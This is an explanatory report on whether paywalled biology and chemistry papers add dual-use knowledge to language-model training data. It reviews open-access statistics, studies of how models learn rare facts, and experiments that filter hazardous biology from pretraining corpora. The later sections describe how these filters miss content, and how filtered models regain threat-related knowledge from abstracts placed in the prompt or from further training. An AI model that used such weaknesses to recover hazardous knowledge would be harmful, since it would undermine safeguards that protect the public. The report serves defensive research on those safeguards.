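|---|---|---|
| *Snapshot 2024* (2024 publications) | 52% (all life sciences) | 38% (all physical sciences) |
| *Does Open Access Foster Interdisciplinary Citation?* (one dataset) | 54% (biology and biochemistry) | 30% |
| *The Nexus of Open Science and Innovation* (all of OpenAlex) | 30% | 24% |

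The last row may be the most relevant to AI training, because a training corpus can include papers from any year. New articles are much more open than the accumulated literature, and a policy that applies only to new articles changes the open share of the whole literature only slowly.

The number of paywalled papers can also grow while their share falls. ACS Publications (2025), the publishing division of the American Chemical Society, states that just under a quarter of its research articles were open access in 2024. The number that were not open access grew from about 48,800 in 2021 to more than 56,300 in 2024. ACS Publications' *Growing Open Access in Chemistry* (2026) gives 22,932 open-access articles for 2025, 27% more than the year before. Across all disciplines, subscription-only output grew by about 2% a year between 2014 and 2024 while its share fell, according to STM.

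### Funders' rules

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, moved the start of its new public access policy forward from January 2026 to July 2025. According to ACS Publications, authors with NIH funding must make their research freely available as soon as it is published. The previous policy allowed a delay of up to twelve months. Authors normally comply by depositing the accepted manuscript in PubMed Central, so the paper is not paywalled.

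This should sharply reduce the number of new paywalled papers in American biomedicine, but most of the counts above end too early to show the effect. The policy does not cover older papers or research without NIH money, which includes much of chemistry. ACS Publications expected other US federal funders to introduce similar rules from January 2026.

A French example suggests how much a funder's policy could increase open access. The national research agency, ANR, has included an open science policy in its calls for proposals since 2019. The open-access rate for chemistry publications from its projects rose from 33% in 2018 to 86% in 2025, the largest increase of any field. Other changes in France during those years may explain part of the increase. Still, the increase makes it hard to argue that something about chemistry itself prevents open publication.

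### Why chemistry is less open

One explanation is that funders have pushed harder for open access in biology. Evans and Botcharova attribute the lead of medicine and the life sciences partly to strong funder mandates. Chemists may also have commercial reasons to hold back. open-access.network's *Open Access in Chemistry* mentions fears that companies will freely reuse published results, and concerns about results protected by patents, but argues that these fears can be dispelled. A paywall does little to keep results from chemical companies, since they can afford subscriptions.

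Where a paper's authors are based probably also affects whether it is paywalled. ACS Publications reports that 60% of its 2025 articles from Europe were open access, compared with 32% of those from the United States and Canada and 13% of those from Asia and the Middle East. *Open-Access Publishing in a Global Context* (2025), by the US statistical agency NCSES, reports a similar pattern across science and engineering, with 29% of 2022 publications from the EU and the UK closed, compared with 48% from the United States and 69% from India. Evans and Botcharova note that subscription publishing remains strong in the physical sciences, particularly in China and India. A field with many authors in those countries will tend to have more paywalled papers, whatever its subject.

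Chemists also share less of their underlying data. PSDI's *Are Chemists Sharing Their Homework?* (2025) describes a study by Bloodworth, Willoughby and Coles of 240 papers from 12 leading organic chemistry journals. Most authors met their journal's requirements, but very few went further, and only 1% of the papers shared original nuclear magnetic resonance data, which chemists use to confirm a molecule's structure. Chemistry World, the magazine of the Royal Society of Chemistry, notes that supplementary data often come as PDF files, which are awkward to reuse. A measurement from a paywalled biology paper is more likely to also be in a public database.

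This makes the availability claim more plausible for chemistry than for biology, but does not settle it, because chemistry is also heavily patented and patents are free to read.

### Other places to find the same facts

A preprint is usually the closest free substitute for a paywalled paper, since it may contain nearly the same text. Biologists adopted preprints earlier than chemists, and some dual-use research has appeared as preprints. ACS Publications' chart of chemistry preprints shows more than 21,500 in 2023 and more than 36,000 in 2025. These are probably running totals, which would mean chemists added roughly 7,700 in 2025. ACS journals alone published more than seven times that many articles without open access in 2024, so preprints cover only a small part of the paywalled chemistry literature. A preprint can also lack experiments that the researchers added during peer review.

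Authors can post free copies of articles that journals keep behind a paywall. NCSES found that such copies were the only free version of 8% of the world's science and engineering publications in 2022, and it classed 45% of publications as closed. STM estimated the closed share at 54% for 2024. Much of the difference is probably due to method, since STM classifies articles by how the publisher provides them, whereas NCSES also checks repositories.

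Doctoral students often publish their main results in a journal and describe the same work in a thesis, with a longer account of the methods that includes failed attempts. Ouvrir la Science's *The 2025 French Open Science Monitor* reports that 76% of French doctoral theses from 2023 were open access, with a higher rate in fundamental biology and a lower one in medical research. Some of the other theses were probably under temporary embargo. These figures cover only one country, but they suggest that much of the detail behind a paywalled paper may be available in a thesis that few people have read.

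Patent law requires applicants to describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to carry it out. Patents also cite scientific papers, and *The Nexus of Open Science and Innovation* found that 53% of the biology papers they cited were open access, but only 27% of the chemistry papers. Inventors in chemistry evidently use a largely paywalled literature, and some of its content must end up in their patents.

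However, a citation is weak evidence that a patent restates facts from a paper, and citation counts don't show how many facts it has taken. Maddi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Discoverability matters*, explain that applicants and examiners cite some papers only to meet disclosure requirements. They therefore compared the wording of patent abstracts with that of the cited papers' abstracts. Patents disproportionately cited articles from certain types of journal, but those articles did not match the patents more closely than other articles did.

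Findings from paywalled papers probably reach training data most often through reviews, textbooks and the introductions of later papers. The rise from 7% to 37% in the study of events shows how much even short texts by other researchers can add. But reviews and abstracts tend to focus on the same headline results, so a detail missing from the abstract is also more likely to be missing from a review. Theses, patents, databases and supplementary files matter more for such details.

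### Subtracting what is free

Combining the two comparisons shows the most that a set of paywalled papers could add. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 paywalled papers on how textile dyes fade in sunlight together contain 100 distinct facts. Their abstracts give 40 of these, leaving 60.

Free sources restate 70 of the 100 facts. It would be wrong to subtract all 70 from the remaining 60, because that would count some facts twice. Suppose that 35 of the 70 are also in the abstracts. The second subtraction is then only 35:

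100 − 40 − (70 − 35) = 25.

The paywalled papers add at most 25 facts that a reader or a model could not get from free text. The true number is lower if the researcher overlooked a thesis or patent that gives some of them, or if a chemist could work some of them out from general principles.

The study of events provides real data for only the first step of this calculation. Of every 100 events in the article bodies, 37 also appeared in some abstract, which leaves 63. The researchers did not then subtract events found in the full text of reviews and other papers, or in theses and patents. No public study appears to have completed the subtraction for a set of paywalled biology or chemistry papers.

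The 25 facts are the most that the paywalled papers could add to a corpus that includes all the free sources. Real corpora have gaps, however. Ai2's filters, for instance, dropped documents that consisted largely of tables or numbers, and a crawler may never find an obscure thesis. If a free source is missing, a paywalled paper could supply the same fact, but so could adding the free source. A paper that repeats a fact already in the corpus may also help the model memorize it.

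The calculation counts all facts equally, though some matter more than others. The remaining 25 would mostly be details that no one thought worth repeating in an abstract or a free source. Many would be trivial, but one of them could matter more to a particular task than the other 75 facts combined. A small remainder therefore means that little knowledge is exclusive to the paywalled papers, but that knowledge may still be important.

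Counting papers instead of facts can overstate how much knowledge is behind the paywall. Suppose there are 40 papers on fading dyes, of which 20 are open access and 20 are paywalled. Suppose also that free sources of every kind contain 225 distinct facts on the subject, including 75 that appear in the paywalled papers. If the paywalled papers contain another 25 facts found nowhere else, the total is 250. Only 10% of the facts are then behind the paywall, even though half of the papers are.

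Counting only the paywalled papers that contain unique facts can still overstate how much information is available only behind paywalls. If the 25 unique facts were spread over 15 of the 20 papers, 75% of the papers would count, even though only 25% of the facts would be unavailable elsewhere. The published open-access shares are all based on counts of papers. ACS Publications reports that about three quarters of its research articles were not open access in 2024. The share of facts in its articles that no free source contains is almost certainly much smaller, but nobody has measured it.

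## Measuring what added papers do to a model's knowledge

A developer can add a paper to a training corpus without the model learning what the paper reports. How well a model recalls a fact depends on how often the fact appears in the corpus, how many ways it is worded, and how large the model is. A fact found only in one paywalled paper appears rarely and usually in a single wording, so it is among the hardest for a model to learn.

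### Rare facts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how repetition in the training data affects a model's knowledge of facts. They took trivia questions, such as where the poet Dante was born, and counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer (here Dante and Florence). BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly with about ten such documents and more than 55% with 10,000. The rare facts were not simply harder, since on a second set of questions, people given the relevant text did best where the documents were fewest.

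These counts overstate how often a fact appeared in the corpus. The researchers read one matched document for each of 300 questions, and only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question.

To test whether repetition causes the difference, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on a filtered web crawl. They then deleted every document matched to a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the corpus, and trained a second model from scratch. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that had originally matched many documents but hardly changed on those that had matched few, because the first model already got most of those wrong. Similarly, including a paywalled paper that is the only source of a fact makes little difference if the model would not have retained the fact anyway.

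Kandpal and colleagues estimated from the trend in BLOOM models that a model would need about a quadrillion weights to do well on rare facts. This estimate is better read as an illustration than a forecast, because the largest models of the time trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, while more recent ones such as Olmo 3 have trained on trillions.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, controlled the amount of repetition by inventing the facts. They generated biographies of imaginary people, each with six attributes such as a birth date and an employer, and trained models on them from scratch. They then estimated how much of this information each model had stored:

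R = (bits of knowledge stored) / (number of weights),

where a bit is the information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. When each fact occurred 1,000 times during training, in any wording, R was about 2. With 100 occurrences it fell to about 1.

At two bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the contents of the English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per weight. Limited storage is therefore unlikely to stop a large model from learning a paywalled finding. Too little repetition is a more likely obstacle, because an enzyme constant printed in only one article occurs once per pass through the training corpus. Allen-Zhu and Li's main results cover 100 and 1,000 occurrences, so they don't show how much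 a model retains after one or two.

How much a model learns from useful text also depends on the rest of its training data. When seven eighths of the training tokens were "junk" with nothing useful to learn, the models stored about 20 times less useful knowledge, even though each useful fact still occurred 100 times. When each fact occurred 1,000 times, the loss was only 1.3-fold. Adding a marker to the useful text, much as a web address identifies the source of a page, reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold. How a developer labels and mixes papers could therefore matter as much as whether it includes them.

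### Several wordings of the same fact

Training a model repeatedly on the same passage may not teach it to answer questions about the content. In *Teaching Specific Scientific Knowledge into Large Language Models through Additional Training*, Hatakeyama-Sato, Igarashi and colleagues (2023) wrote a 160-word account of an imaginary chemistry experiment and trained Meta's Llama 2 on it. They then asked five questions and scored the answers from 0 to 1 by the keywords they contained. The version with 7 billion weights memorized the passage but scored only 0.1 to 0.3, however many times it was trained on the original text.

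The researchers then had GPT-4 rewrite the account as an interview, an article, a textbook passage and a set of questions and answers. With at least three versions and five passes through them, scores rose above 0.7. Machine translations into several other languages also helped. Larger models still needed variety. Versions of Llama 2 with up to 70 billion weights scored between 0.1 and 0.5 when trained on only the original text.

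The experiment used further training on a tiny amount of text, which differs a lot from pretraining, and one imaginary document is a narrow basis for a general rule. But it suggests that a famous paywalled result, which other researchers have described in their own words, is much easier for a model to learn than a number that nobody has repeated. A large collection of paywalled papers could therefore do more than add new facts, because the papers cite one another and would supply new wordings of findings already in the corpus.

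### Recall in larger models

More recent work includes much larger models. For *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026), the researchers asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from broad subjects with millions of publications to narrow ones with fewer than 50. An automated checker compared the titles, authors and other details with public indexes and scored each reference. For 16 open models with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights, the scores roughly followed

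quality = σ(α · log₁₀ P + β · log₁₀ S + γ),

where P is the number of weights and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the data, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) keeps the result between 0 and 1. The formula explained 60% of the variation in scores across the four families of models, and 74% to 94% within a single family.

In the middle of this curve, scores were about 0.22 higher for a Llama model with ten times as many weights, but only about 0.08 higher for a topic with ten times as many publications. At those rates, a topic would need roughly 600 times as many publications to match the effect of a tenfold larger model. Smith and colleagues suggest that publications have a weak effect because further papers on a topic mostly introduce new facts instead of repeating old ones.

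These results are only indirect evidence about paywalled papers. The titles and authors of paywalled papers are free to read, and a model can learn them from other papers' reference lists without training on the full text. Each model also selected its own ten references, which probably favoured the best-known works.

Even large models can have trouble with rare facts. In tests for *Anchored Decoding* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote biographies of people ranging from well known to obscure. Its statements about rare and very rare names were substantially less accurate than its statements about frequent ones.

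### What a model can learn from facts that occur once

The evidence so far suggests that a fact found in only one paper has little effect on a model, but this may be true only of recalling the fact, not of the model's abilities. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, studied "monofacts", facts that occur exactly once in the training data. They trained models to propose chemical formulas with specified properties and changes to DNA sequences to produce a chosen pattern of gene regulation. They counted a correct answer as a discovery if it came from a test set newer than the model's original training data. Training sets with a higher proportion of monofacts led to more discoveries in both families of open models they tested.

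Their explanation builds on an old idea in statistics: if many items in a sample occur only once, many others probably remain unseen. A birdwatcher who has recorded 20 species once each has probably missed more species than one who has recorded every species dozens of times. Under several simplifying assumptions, Uzunoglu and colleagues derive an upper limit on D, the expected probability that a model's output is a discovery:

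D ≤ β · (μ + CE + √(3 ln(3/δ)/N)).

μ is the number of monofacts divided by N, the number of training documents. β (unrelated to the constant in the previous formula) is the highest probability that any plausible but unseen candidate is true. CE measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the true frequencies. The last term accounts for chance in the choice of training documents and shrinks as N grows. δ is the probability that the limit fails.

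By the same reasoning, a model that makes discoveries also makes false statements. If half of the plausible candidates it proposes are true, it makes one false statement for every discovery.

This result is the best argument that paywalled papers could matter even if a model recalls few of them exactly, because tables in scientific papers are full of measurements that appear only once. It fits with the improvement that Wei and colleagues got from retraining enzyme programs on values from full texts. In both cases, however, the researchers trained on data prepared for the task, not on running text, and did not test whether facts from free sources alone would have produced the same gain.

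### The data compliance gap

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, came closest to testing what a developer loses by respecting publishers' wishes. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and removed every site whose robots.txt file blocked at least one of a list of AI crawlers in January 2025. This left a "compliant" corpus with 8% fewer tokens. They defined the data compliance gap as the difference in performance between models that differ only in whether their training included the removed sites:

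gap = score with the blocked sites − score without them.

Two experiments measured the effect. The first trained two models from scratch, each with 1.5 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens. The second continued pretraining a model partly trained on the compliant corpus, with or without data from certain blocked sites.

When models were trained from scratch, there was almost no gap in general knowledge. Averaged over ten standard benchmarks, the model trained with the blocked sites scored 42.5 and the compliant model 42.8. On one benchmark the compliant model was 5.3 points ahead, a sign of how much the scores of such small models can vary. Removing a further 1,158 news sites gave an average of 42.6. There was a noticeable gap on facts from tables and lists, and on false statements designed to fool a model. Fan and colleagues think the gap for tables and lists arose because biomedical and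 mathematical sites contain many of them.

For the continued pretraining, the researchers restored news sites, medical sites, and mathematics and science sites separately. They tested the models on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, and on a set of claims about public health and science (the "domain test" below).

| Sites restored | PubMedQA, 100 billion tokens | Domain test, 100 billion tokens | PubMedQA, 1.7 trillion tokens | Domain test, 1.7 trillion tokens |
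|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4 | 41.5 | 61.4 | 44.5 |
| News | 57.2 | 41.3 | 61.2 | 44.7 |
| Medical | 57.0 | 42.1 | 63.0 | 46.9 |
| Mathematics and science | 56.6 | 41.6 | 61.6 | 45.6 |

After the long training, restoring the medical sites raised the PubMedQA score by 1.6 points and the domain test score by 2.4. After the short training, the PubMedQA score fell by 0.4 points and the domain test score rose by 0.6. Fan and colleagues conclude that medical sites produce a noticeable gap when a developer adds them late in training.

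The size of the tests makes this less certain. PubMedQA has 500 test questions, so the standard error of a score of 61.4% is

√(0.614 × 0.386 / 500) ≈ 0.022,

or 2.2 percentage points. The gain of 1.6 points amounts to eight questions. (*BioMamba* gives a sense of how wide the uncertainty can be: the paper (2024) reports a PubMedQA score of 73.0% on 200 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from 66.5% to 78.7%.)

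Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise than this suggests, because only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If there are d such questions, the standard error of the net gain is about √d questions. A net gain of eight would be two standard errors if d were 16, with the model trained on the restored sites right on 12 and the other model right on 4. For two small models with different training data, d would probably be far more than 16 out of 500 questions. Fan and colleagues do not report how many questions the domain test has. If chance affected the two scores independently, the test would need about 3,400 questions for a gain of 2.4 points to reach two standard errors.

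Chance also affects training itself, and the rows for unrelated sites give a rough idea of how much. After the long training, restoring mathematics and science sites raised the domain test score by 1.1 points. Restoring the medical sites still gave the highest score on both tests, at least 1.3 points above any other row, so a small real effect is plausible. But according to the caption of a chart in the paper's appendix, which covers all the categories of factual knowledge, the gap is less prominent after longer training. That fits poorly with a medical effect that appears mainly after long training.

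Even if the effect is real, paywalled papers did not cause it. The nine medical sites were WebMD, Healthline, Medical News Today, MedicineNet, eMedicineHealth, Psych Central, Medical Xpress, BioMed Central and JAMA Network. Most of them publish health information for the public. BioMed Central publishes open-access journals. Only JAMA Network has subscription journals, and a crawler without a subscription would often have received only their abstracts. The mathematics and science group included elsevier.com, the publisher's main company site, but most of Elsevier's articles are on a separate platform.

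Removing a site also did not remove everything it had published. In the compliant corpus, 0.64% of documents still shared a run of 50 words with Medical Xpress, compared with 0.70% in the full corpus. Some of these were copies on other sites, and others came from press releases that Medical Xpress had republished. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a developer obeying opt-outs, which is less drastic than removing the information.

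### Abstracts compared with full texts

In the best-known comparison of abstracts with full texts, *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (2020), Gu, Tinn and colleagues trained two versions of PubMedBERT, a model with 100 million weights that learns by filling in missing words. They trained one on 3.2 billion words of PubMed abstracts and the other on the abstracts plus full-text articles from PubMed Central, 16.8 billion words in all. They tested both on 13 datasets. They also trained a third version on the larger corpus for 60% longer.

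| Test | Abstracts | Abstracts and full texts | Abstracts and full texts, longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 81.16 | 81.01 | 81.50 |
| PubMedQA | 55.84 | 61.02 | 60.02 |
| BioASQ (yes-or-no questions) | 87.56 | 83.43 | 87.20 |
| Similarity of sentences | 92.30 | 90.39 | 92.31 |
| Interactions between drugs | 82.36 | 83.56 | 82.06 |

Full text had almost no effect on the overall score. The PubMedQA score rose by 5 points, but the BioASQ score fell by 4. BioASQ has 140 test questions, so its standard error is nearly 3 points. Longer training produced a small overall gain, but the researchers did not train the abstracts-only version for longer, so it is unclear whether full text caused the gain.

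Gu and colleagues suggest that full texts contain more noise, that the articles in PubMed Central are not typical of the literature, and that the model needed more training to benefit from full texts. The amount of training supports the third explanation. The first full-text version had five times as much text but the same number of training steps, so if the run sampled all the text evenly, the model saw each passage about a fifth as often. The comparison changed how often passages were repeated as well as the kind of text.

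The tests were also unsuitable for measuring what a model learns from the body of a paper. Most of them draw on abstracts. PubMedQA and BioASQ supply the relevant passage with each question, so a model can do well without recalling anything from training. The model was also trained further on examples of each task before the test. A version trained on full texts could have retained thousands more measurements without any change in its score.

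Other researchers have used the two versions of PubMedBERT on other tasks, with similarly mixed results. In *Scientific Language Models for Biomedical Knowledge Base Completion* (2021), Nadkarni, Wadden and colleagues trained them further to predict missing links between drugs, diseases and genes. On their main measure, the abstracts-only version did better on two datasets (60.8 to 59.9 and 34.3 to 34.2) and the full-text version did better on the third (51.7 to 50.8). *ProtST* (2023) used them as part of a model of proteins. The full-text version was better on all four measures of predicting a protein's location in a cell, but worse on 10 of the 12 measures of how mutations affect a protein. These studies test the same pair of models, so they add new tasks but do not repeat the comparison of training data.

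More biomedical text of the same kind did not help much either. *The Effects of In-domain Corpus Size on pre-training BERT* (2022) compared models trained on 4, 8 and 12 gigabytes of text. They scored 87.7, 87.9 and 88.0 on recognising disease names, and 54.9, 53.4 and 55.2 on PubMedQA.

*BioBART* (2022), which introduced a biomedical model that generates text, cited the PubMedBERT result as the reason for training only on abstracts. That choice was reasonable for tasks based on abstracts, but the paper therefore did not test whether full text would help with other tasks.

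*LitBench* (2026) reports that pretraining on the full texts of papers improved performance on a set of literature tasks. The baseline had no such pretraining, so the result doesn't show whether full texts helped more than abstracts alone would have.

### Chemistry models

Chemistry has several specialised models but no published comparison like PubMedBERT's. *Exploring the Benefits of Domain-Pretraining of Generative Large Language Models for Chemistry* (Acharya, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained from scratch on 53 million abstracts, about 10 billion tokens, with a focus on chemistry. It compares them with two general models of the same designs, GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) and BLOOM (3 billion weights).

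On high-school chemistry questions with four options, where guessing would give 25%, the models trained on abstracts scored between 21% and 27%. They did better on college chemistry, where their best score was 36%, compared with 28% for the better general model. After further training on five chemistry tasks, the GPT-2 version trained on abstracts classified chemical names slightly better than the general GPT-2 (0.816 against 0.787), but the BLOOM version did far worse than the general BLOOM (0.433 against 0.813). In several cases the models produced blank answers.

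This is weak evidence that abstracts teach some chemistry, because the comparison was with general models trained on entirely different corpora. Acharya and colleagues did not train a version on full texts, so the result provides no evidence about what full texts would add.

*Developing ChemDFM as a large language foundation model for chemistry* (2024) describes ChemDFM, a chemistry model trained on 3.9 million open-access papers and 1,400 books. Comparing its scores with those of the models trained on abstracts would not isolate the effect of full text, because ChemDFM also trained on textbooks and had a different training process. Since all the papers were open-access, its results don't show what paywalled papers would add.

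In a second experiment, Hatakeyama-Sato and colleagues collected about 65,000 open-access articles from Springer Nature, mostly on chemistry, physics and materials, and had another model write questions about 250 of them. Training Llama 2 on the abstracts and conclusions of those 250 papers did not significantly improve its answers and sometimes made them worse. Training on the introductions and their translations helped slightly. One of the best scores for overlap with the reference answers was about 0.15, up from 0.12 before training.

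The experiment mainly shows that training on one part of a paper does not teach a model what is in another part. The questions came from the introductions, and the abstracts and conclusions often did not contain the answers, so the model may still have learned what the abstracts did contain. The researchers did not train the model on the methods and results sections or ask about them, and those are the parts that a paywall most often hides.

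Specialised models also matter less than they did. Ostarkov (2026), in *General-purpose foundation models surpass specialized ones on chemical property prediction tasks*, found that general models now predict chemical properties better than models designed for chemistry. The strongest models' chemical knowledge therefore depends on their broad pretraining corpora, and these are the corpora whose papers outsiders know least about.

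### The missing measurements

These experiments tested trivia, references, medical questions, school chemistry and the ability to process biomedical text. None measured dual-use capability or compared paywalled papers with free sources. Some research teams have studied what happens when a developer removes hazard-related papers, but that separates papers by subject, not by whether they are paywalled.

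The matched comparisons also used small models. Kandpal and colleagues' retrained model had 4.8 billion weights, Fan and colleagues' models had 1.5 billion, and PubMedBERT had 100 million. In another test, Fan and colleagues used a large model, DeepSeek-R1, to write 1,000 four-option questions based on New York Times articles. The model trained with the blocked sites answered 28.9% correctly and the compliant model 27.5%. Both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, and they differ by only about one standard error of either score. GPT-4o answered 89.8% correctly without access to the articles. It may have learned the facts in training or worked out many answers from the options, but either way the small models' scores are a poor guide to its abilities.

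Paywalled papers could affect a larger model either more or less than a smaller one. A larger model is more likely to retain a fact that occurs only once, so a paper with unique facts would add more to its knowledge. But it also learns more from the freely available text in its corpus and can infer more from general principles, so the paper may add less.

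## Judging what filtering by subject removes

To filter pretraining data, developers typically use a program to score each document for its connection to a hazard, then discard those that score above a threshold. To measure the effect, researchers train one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered corpus, then give both the same tests.

These matched comparisons are the closest public evidence on dual-use knowledge because their tests cover hazards rather than trivia or general medicine. But they do not isolate the effect of paywalled papers, because the filter removes both free and paywalled text on a subject.

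### How a filter chooses documents

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed experiment of this kind. A team from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in a final phase, on 50 billion more tokens with a larger share of scientific text and of questions with answers. The models differed only in the filtering of their data.

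The researchers built the filter from two labelled sets of PubMed papers, 24,453 on subjects related to biological threats and 66,360 on general biology. They used a language model to extract technical terms from the first set and kept 6,178 that were fairly specific to it. Any document containing at least two of these terms was a candidate for removal.

The strong filter removed every candidate, or 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final phase. The weak filter also removed every candidate in the main phase. In the final phase, it removed only the candidates flagged by a small classifier trained on the labelled papers, or 4.96% of documents.

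Much of the removed text had nothing to do with biological threats. In tests on labelled documents, the term list caught 98% of the threat-related ones, but 42% to 56% of the documents it flagged were false alarms, depending on the test set. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure the error rate on the real corpus. Even the weak filter discarded an encyclopedia article about a basketball tournament cut short by COVID-19, a news story about oil prices, and a forum question about making software harder to reverse-engineer.

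Document length is the detail that matters most for the question of paywalls. Most of the documents removed in the final phase came from peS2o, the collection of papers and abstracts that the Common Pile also draws on. The researchers had included 31.1 million peS2o documents totaling 11.45 billion tokens. These averaged about 370 tokens each, roughly the length of an abstract, while Ai2's academic PDFs averaged about 9,600 tokens.

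Most of the scientific documents that the filter removed were probably abstracts, which are normally free to read even when the article is paywalled. But a low average length doesn't rule out a minority of long documents, which could hold much of the text. If one document in 40 were a 5,000-token article and the rest were 250-token abstracts, the average would still be about 370 tokens, and the articles would supply a third of the text.

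### What WMDP-Bio measures

O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on a 1,273-question version of WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced the full benchmark, which had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, written by experts at a cost of more than $200,000.

To avoid spreading dangerous knowledge, the benchmark's designers wrote questions about what they call "precursors, neighbors, and components" of hazardous information, and removed sensitive and export-controlled material. Many researchers use the benchmark because they can share its questions and publish scores on them.

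WMDP-Bio tests factual knowledge. A model that scores poorly probably can't plan an experiment or find out why one failed, but a model could score well and still be unable to do either.

A model can also guess well on multiple-choice questions. Always selecting the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, against 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues showed three other language models the answer options without the questions, and found 405 questions that all three got right. Removing these left 868 "robust" questions. They also built a version with 1,076 questions in which the model is not shown the options together. They calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer separately and count the most probable as its choice.

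### Scores with and without the filtered text

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all 1,273 questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| 405 questions guessable from the options | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| 868 robust questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| 1,076 questions without visible options | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
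| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Because guessing earns 25%, the raw scores understate the effect. A fairer measure is the share of above-chance performance that filtering removes:

share lost = (a_unfiltered − a_filtered) / (a_unfiltered − 0.25),

where a is the proportion of correct answers. On the robust questions, the weak filter removed (43.2 − 33.9)/(43.2 − 25), or about half. It removed 84% on the questions without visible options, and the strong filter removed everything above chance.

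These differences are too large to be explained by which questions happened to be chosen. The standard error of a score of 43.2% on 868 questions is about 1.7 points, and the fall was 9.3 points. The researchers also tried two other combinations of the filters, and all four combinations cut the average of the two harder tests from about 40% to between 30% and 31%. By contrast, the difference between the strong and weak filters on the robust questions is well within the sampling error.

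A filtered model might do badly because it had seen fewer multiple-choice questions about biology and was less used to the format. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered model further on almost 99,000 multiple-choice questions, which they had also filtered. Both models gained about two points on the robust questions, so the gap between them remained and unfamiliarity with the format can't explain it.

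Filtering did little damage to other abilities. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points. The weak filter left it almost unchanged and raised the general average, though nearly all of that rise came from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. General tests could easily miss harm to a specialised field, and a filter with so many false alarms must have removed much ordinary medicine.

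There are two reasons to expect filtering to affect actual hazardous knowledge less than it affects scores on this benchmark. First, the labelled papers that shaped the filter include the papers from which experts wrote the WMDP-Bio questions, so the filter suits this test unusually well. Second, the models were weak for their size. Llama 3.1 8B, which has slightly more weights but was trained on far more text, scored 72.4% on the full set of questions. A stronger model might work out some of the missing answers from the biology that the filter left in.

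Filtering kept knowledge out of the models' weights but did not stop them from using it when it appeared in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of threat-related papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Later training on relevant text could also restore some of the lost knowledge, although filtering resisted this much better than safeguards added after pretraining.

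### Filters at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has reported a smaller effect from a broader filter. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to filter out harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They pretrained pairs of models, one on ordinary data and one on filtered data with the same number of documents, and tested them on WMDP questions.

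The filtered model scored 30.8% and the unfiltered one 33.7%, each with a stated uncertainty of 0.4 points. By the formula above, filtering removed

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33%

of above-chance performance. If the uncertainties are standard errors, chance is an unlikely explanation. Scores for prose, code, general knowledge and ordinary chemistry and biology showed no significant drop, while those for mathematics were noisier.

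The one-third reduction is small in absolute terms because the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above guessing and therefore had little relevant knowledge to lose. Chen and colleagues describe the model only as medium-sized and don't give the share of the corpus they removed. This makes their result hard to compare with O'Brien and colleagues' figures, which also come from different questions, models and filters.

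The study is more useful as a warning about how hard filters are to build. Chen and colleagues tested several classifiers on harmful and harmless documents written by language models. The best, a large model given written instructions about what to flag, scored 0.96 on F1, which combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flagged documents that are harmful. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. But when the researchers filtered the real corpus with the small classifier and then an instruction-based one, the model trained on the filtered corpus scored slightly higher on harmful questions. The small classifier alone worked better. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

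OpenAI has said that it filters training data, but not how much difference this makes. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it reused filters from GPT-4o to filter the pretraining data of its two open-weight gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and modify, for harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biology. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) adds that OpenAI also roughly halved several biology-related datasets. Neither document gives scores for a version trained without these measures.

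If a developer drops half the documents in a dataset at random, a fact that appears in only one document has a 50% chance of disappearing, while a fact that appears in ten has a chance of (1/2)^10, or about 0.1%. OpenAI has not explained how it reduced its datasets, but if it dropped whole documents, findings that nobody had repeated would have been the most likely to disappear. A model would also have been least likely to learn those findings even from the full datasets.

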